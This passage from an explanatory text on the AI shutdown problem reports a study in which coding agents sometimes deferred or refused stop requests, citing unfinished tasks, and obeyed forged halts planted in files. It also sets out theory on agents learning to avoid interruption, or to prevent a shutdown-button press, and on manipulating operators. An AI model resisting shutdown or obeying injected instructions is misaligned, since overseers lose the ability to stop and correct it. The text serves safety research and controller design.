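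*Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model that separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The shutdown variable covers the agent and any subagents. For example, the refund agent could reply "I stop" while its delivery helper keeps working. The model also includes an earlier decision by the agent that can influence what the human does.

### Stop requests in recorded runs

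*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance by cutting off recordings of working agents at various points, adding a request to stop and asking a model for its next reply. The model could stop, defer the stop, refuse it or ask the controller to check the request's digital signature. After a check, the model could reply again.

The six requests, all of which explicitly told the agent to stop, were a plain instruction, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the run had used 95 per cent of its token budget. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. With six requests, 50 recordings from each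 source, ten positions per recording and seven models, the planned total was 63,000 tests.

A reply counted as a stop only if the model formally chose to stop, with or without checking the signature. Deferring, refusing or issuing more task commands counted as non-compliance. Replies that did none of these, such as empty ones, counted as neither. Each cell below gives the percentage of stops, followed by the percentage of non-compliance:

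| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4 / 0.9 | 73.9 / 11.7 | 89.9 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6 / 3.6 | 71.5 / 8.5 | 97.4 / 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3 / 0.3 | 94.1 / 3.9 | 93.1 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 / 0.6 | 98.8 / 1.1 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.4 / 0.4 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 98.0 / 0.0 |
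| Fable 5 | 97.1 / 0.1 | 93.9 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 |

A model can have a low non-compliance rate without always stopping. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies, but 6.1 per cent of its replies registered no decision. For someone who urgently needs to end a run, the percentage of stops is more useful than the non-compliance rate.

Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the failures. In SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or that the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 responded to the budget warning by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

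Some models also seem to have misunderstood the options. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of the plain stop requests in SWE-chat and accounted for nearly all the non-compliance with that request. In almost half of the non-compliant replies to the plain request, the model agreed to stop but chose "defer". That looks more like confusion than resistance, though a controller that took "defer" literally would still continue the run.

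### Genuine and forged requests

An agent that obeys every stop request will also obey forged ones. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 fake emergency halts per model in files and query results that the agent read while working, and gave the agent no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Grok 4.6 for 15, GPT-5.6-Sol for 12, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

They also sent genuine requests without the signature check, and report that non-compliance rose sharply, for example from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2. Part of that rise comes from a change in counting, because in these runs a reply with no decision counted as non-compliance. The share of stops, which is a fairer comparison, fell from 93.9 to 77.0 per cent for Fable 5 and from 73.9 to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, but rose from 71.5 to 93.3 per cent for DeepSeek. The runs without the check were much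 smaller, with about 300 replies per model on each benchmark.

A controller that doesn't depend on the model's output avoids this dilemma. The shop can send stop orders through a channel that customers can't write to, and ordinary code can check who sent them. A customer who hides "emergency halt" in a complaint then can't trigger the controller, although the model may still follow the instruction and end its own run.

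### What recordings leave out

The test controller blocked every task command the models proposed, so a model's choice to stop did not show that any process had ended. The SWE-chat recordings may also have come from a different model than the one under test, and the replay did not restore the developer's files exactly.

More importantly, the models had no chance to act before the request to stop arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making that request would score as fully compliant. In other tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism.

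Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave a set of real-use transcripts. SWE-chat is therefore the more realistic test, but the scores don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised that they were being tested.

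In SWE-chat, four models each gave almost 3,000 replies, none of them non-compliant. If the replies were independent, that would put the true rate of non-compliance below about 0.1 per cent, as with the 3,000 clean refund tests. But the replies come from only 50 sessions, so the bound could be as high as 5.8 per cent. All three sources are also about software, so the rates may not carry over to refunds.

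### Learning to avoid interruption

Most goals are easier to achieve while an agent is still running, which gives it a possible reason to resist being stopped. In 2015, Nate Soares and co-authors set out four requirements for what they called a corrigible agent, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026):

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
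- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how an agent that learns from rewards might come to avoid interruption. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where operators sometimes interrupt it, and an interrupted step earns nothing. It can also earn 0.9 points per step where nobody interrupts it. Each point is worth half as much as a point one step earlier:

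```
without interruptions:
    first route    1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...               = 2
    second route   0.9 × 2                           = 1.8

with interruptions at least half the time:
    first route    less than 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.75
    second route   still                               1.8
```

An agent that learns from the interruptions will therefore choose the second route, where the operators can't stop it.

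Their definition of safe interruptibility treats an interruption as something imposed on the agent. Let I, between 0 and 1, say how strongly a situation calls for an interruption, and let θ limit how often the interruption takes effect:

```
P(action) = θ × I × P_forced(action) + (1 − θ × I) × P_own(action)
```

P_own is the agent's own decision rule, and P_forced is the behaviour that the operators impose. P_own is safely interruptible if, for every I and P_forced, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which P_own becomes as good as the best possible rule. Both rules are judged from situations that the interrupted agent reached, as though nobody would interrupt it again. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two rules vanish. θ has to rise gradually because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn.

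Whether a learning method is safely interruptible depends on which next action it learns from. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a score for each action in each situation. Q-learning updates a score using the best available next action, so a forced action doesn't distort what it learns, and the method is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so an interruption lowers the score of whatever led to it. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own rule for choosing actions instead of the forced one.

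These proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent keeps exploring and can reach any situation from any other. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the decision rule directly, can easily be made safe. Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models uses such methods, so the proofs offer little assurance about the refund agent.

### Thornley's theorems

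In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability that the button is pressed. Saying that the agent "prefers" something means that it acts as if it did.

The first theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
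2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. Shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

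Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Suppose that running on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, and that the probability of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one:

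```
prevent:  0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
leave:    0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.0
cause:    0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6
```

The theorem also covers agents that don't calculate averages like this. Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome or the other. The third implies that agents patient enough to be useful will accept worse results now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

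### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes its use in arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe because nobody could shut it down. In his view, the first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. The agent might still obey a request to stop, just as his dog wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

A request to stop can change an agent's preference in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose shutting down is worth 4 to the agent, while continuing is worth 10 if all is well and −100 if it leads to disaster. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, continuing is worth 8.9 on average, so it prefers to continue. If the request raises that chance to 10 per cent, continuing is worth −1 on average, and the agent prefers to shut down. Second, an agent that cares about people's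 wishes may object to tampering with the button after a request, which violates the sixth condition.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game between an agent and the person it assists. The goal is an agent that always has a better choice than blocking a shutdown that should happen or causing one that should not.

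Thorstad's argument works only if the agent takes the request seriously. Thornley had already argued that it could be hard to build agents that always do what people want, and that it would also be hard to train them to be averse to tampering. Thorstad replies that obeying imperfectly is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He adds that experiments on shutdown resistance involved no serious harm, and that clearer instructions nearly eliminated the resistance.

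The ShutdownMod results, which Thornley co-authored, show that agents don't always stop even when the request is confirmed. But those requests interrupted ordinary software work and contained no warning of catastrophe, so the results don't refute Thorstad's main point. The shop has a more modest concern, since an agent that ignores one stop order in 20 is a nuisance even if it would never endanger anyone.

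Thorstad also objects that some remedies reduce an agent's performance. Carissa Cullen and co-authors (2026) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that an agent gains nothing by prolonging its run and chooses at random between the available lengths. Suppose a simulated agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100 coins, while the trained agent averages 50.5. The trained agent still gets a perfect score for "usefulness", because the score compares it only with the best result for each length.

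Thorstad writes that Cullen and co-authors acknowledge that this score differs from ordinary usefulness, so they may be accepting weaker performance in exchange for safer shutdown behaviour. That trade-off is easier to justify for an agent that could disable its off-switch than for one that has no access to it.

### When the agent's consent doesn't matter

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no way to interfere with its own shutdown. Thornley observes that whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. For an agent that can interfere, its own goals matter as well:

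| | Agent cannot alter or escape the mechanism | Agent can |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | Run ends | Run ends |
| Agent does not comply | Run ends | Run may continue |

The refund agent belongs in the left column as long as its tools can only read orders, issue refunds and send emails. The controller would then end the run even if the agent refused every request to stop. The halting proof assumes that this column applies, because it is a proof about the controller's code as written. It therefore depends on an assumption about what the agent is able to do, but not on the model's willingness to stop.

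A builder can check that assumption with an invariance argument, like the one for the step counter. The builder first lists everything the stop depends on, such as the controller's code, the counter, the clock, the settings and the channel for stop orders. The builder must then show that the agent can't change any of these at the start, and that no action it can take would let it change them later or call a model without the controller counting the call.

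The agent's access can grow during a run, which makes the last part difficult. PocketOS's coding agent found an access token on its own, and OpenAI's September agent reached an outside chatbot. Both cases show that a builder can be wrong about what an agent can reach, though neither shows an agent disabling its own stop.

The check is manageable if the agent has only three narrow tools. If it can run arbitrary commands, the argument also depends on the operating system and network having no flaws the agent could exploit. Running the controller on a separate machine, with credentials the agent doesn't have, removes many of the ways the agent could interfere with it. But a new model that is better at finding flaws could make that assumption false even if the controller hasn't changed, so the builder has to check again whenever the model or its tools change.

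A stop order also depends on people, whom an agent may be able to influence. The refund agent could email the clerk to say that a manager had approved the suspicious refunds. It couldn't get past the step limit this way unless someone was willing to raise the limit on request. Perez notes that legal requirements for a stop rarely specify how to handle resistance or evasion.

A builder can't rely on compliance as a backup, because an agent that has disabled the enforcement may also refuse to stop. Compliance can still help a run end tidily. The controller can ask the model to wrap up, allow it two more steps within the original limit and then end the run whatever it replies. A cooperative agent can use those steps to note which refunds are still pending. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that a completely different solution from theirs may be needed when interruptions are announced in advance and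 the agent should prepare for the stop as well as not resist it. Advance notice also gives an uncooperative agent time to act, so when a clerk suspects fraud, the controller should end the run without first asking the agent to wrap up.
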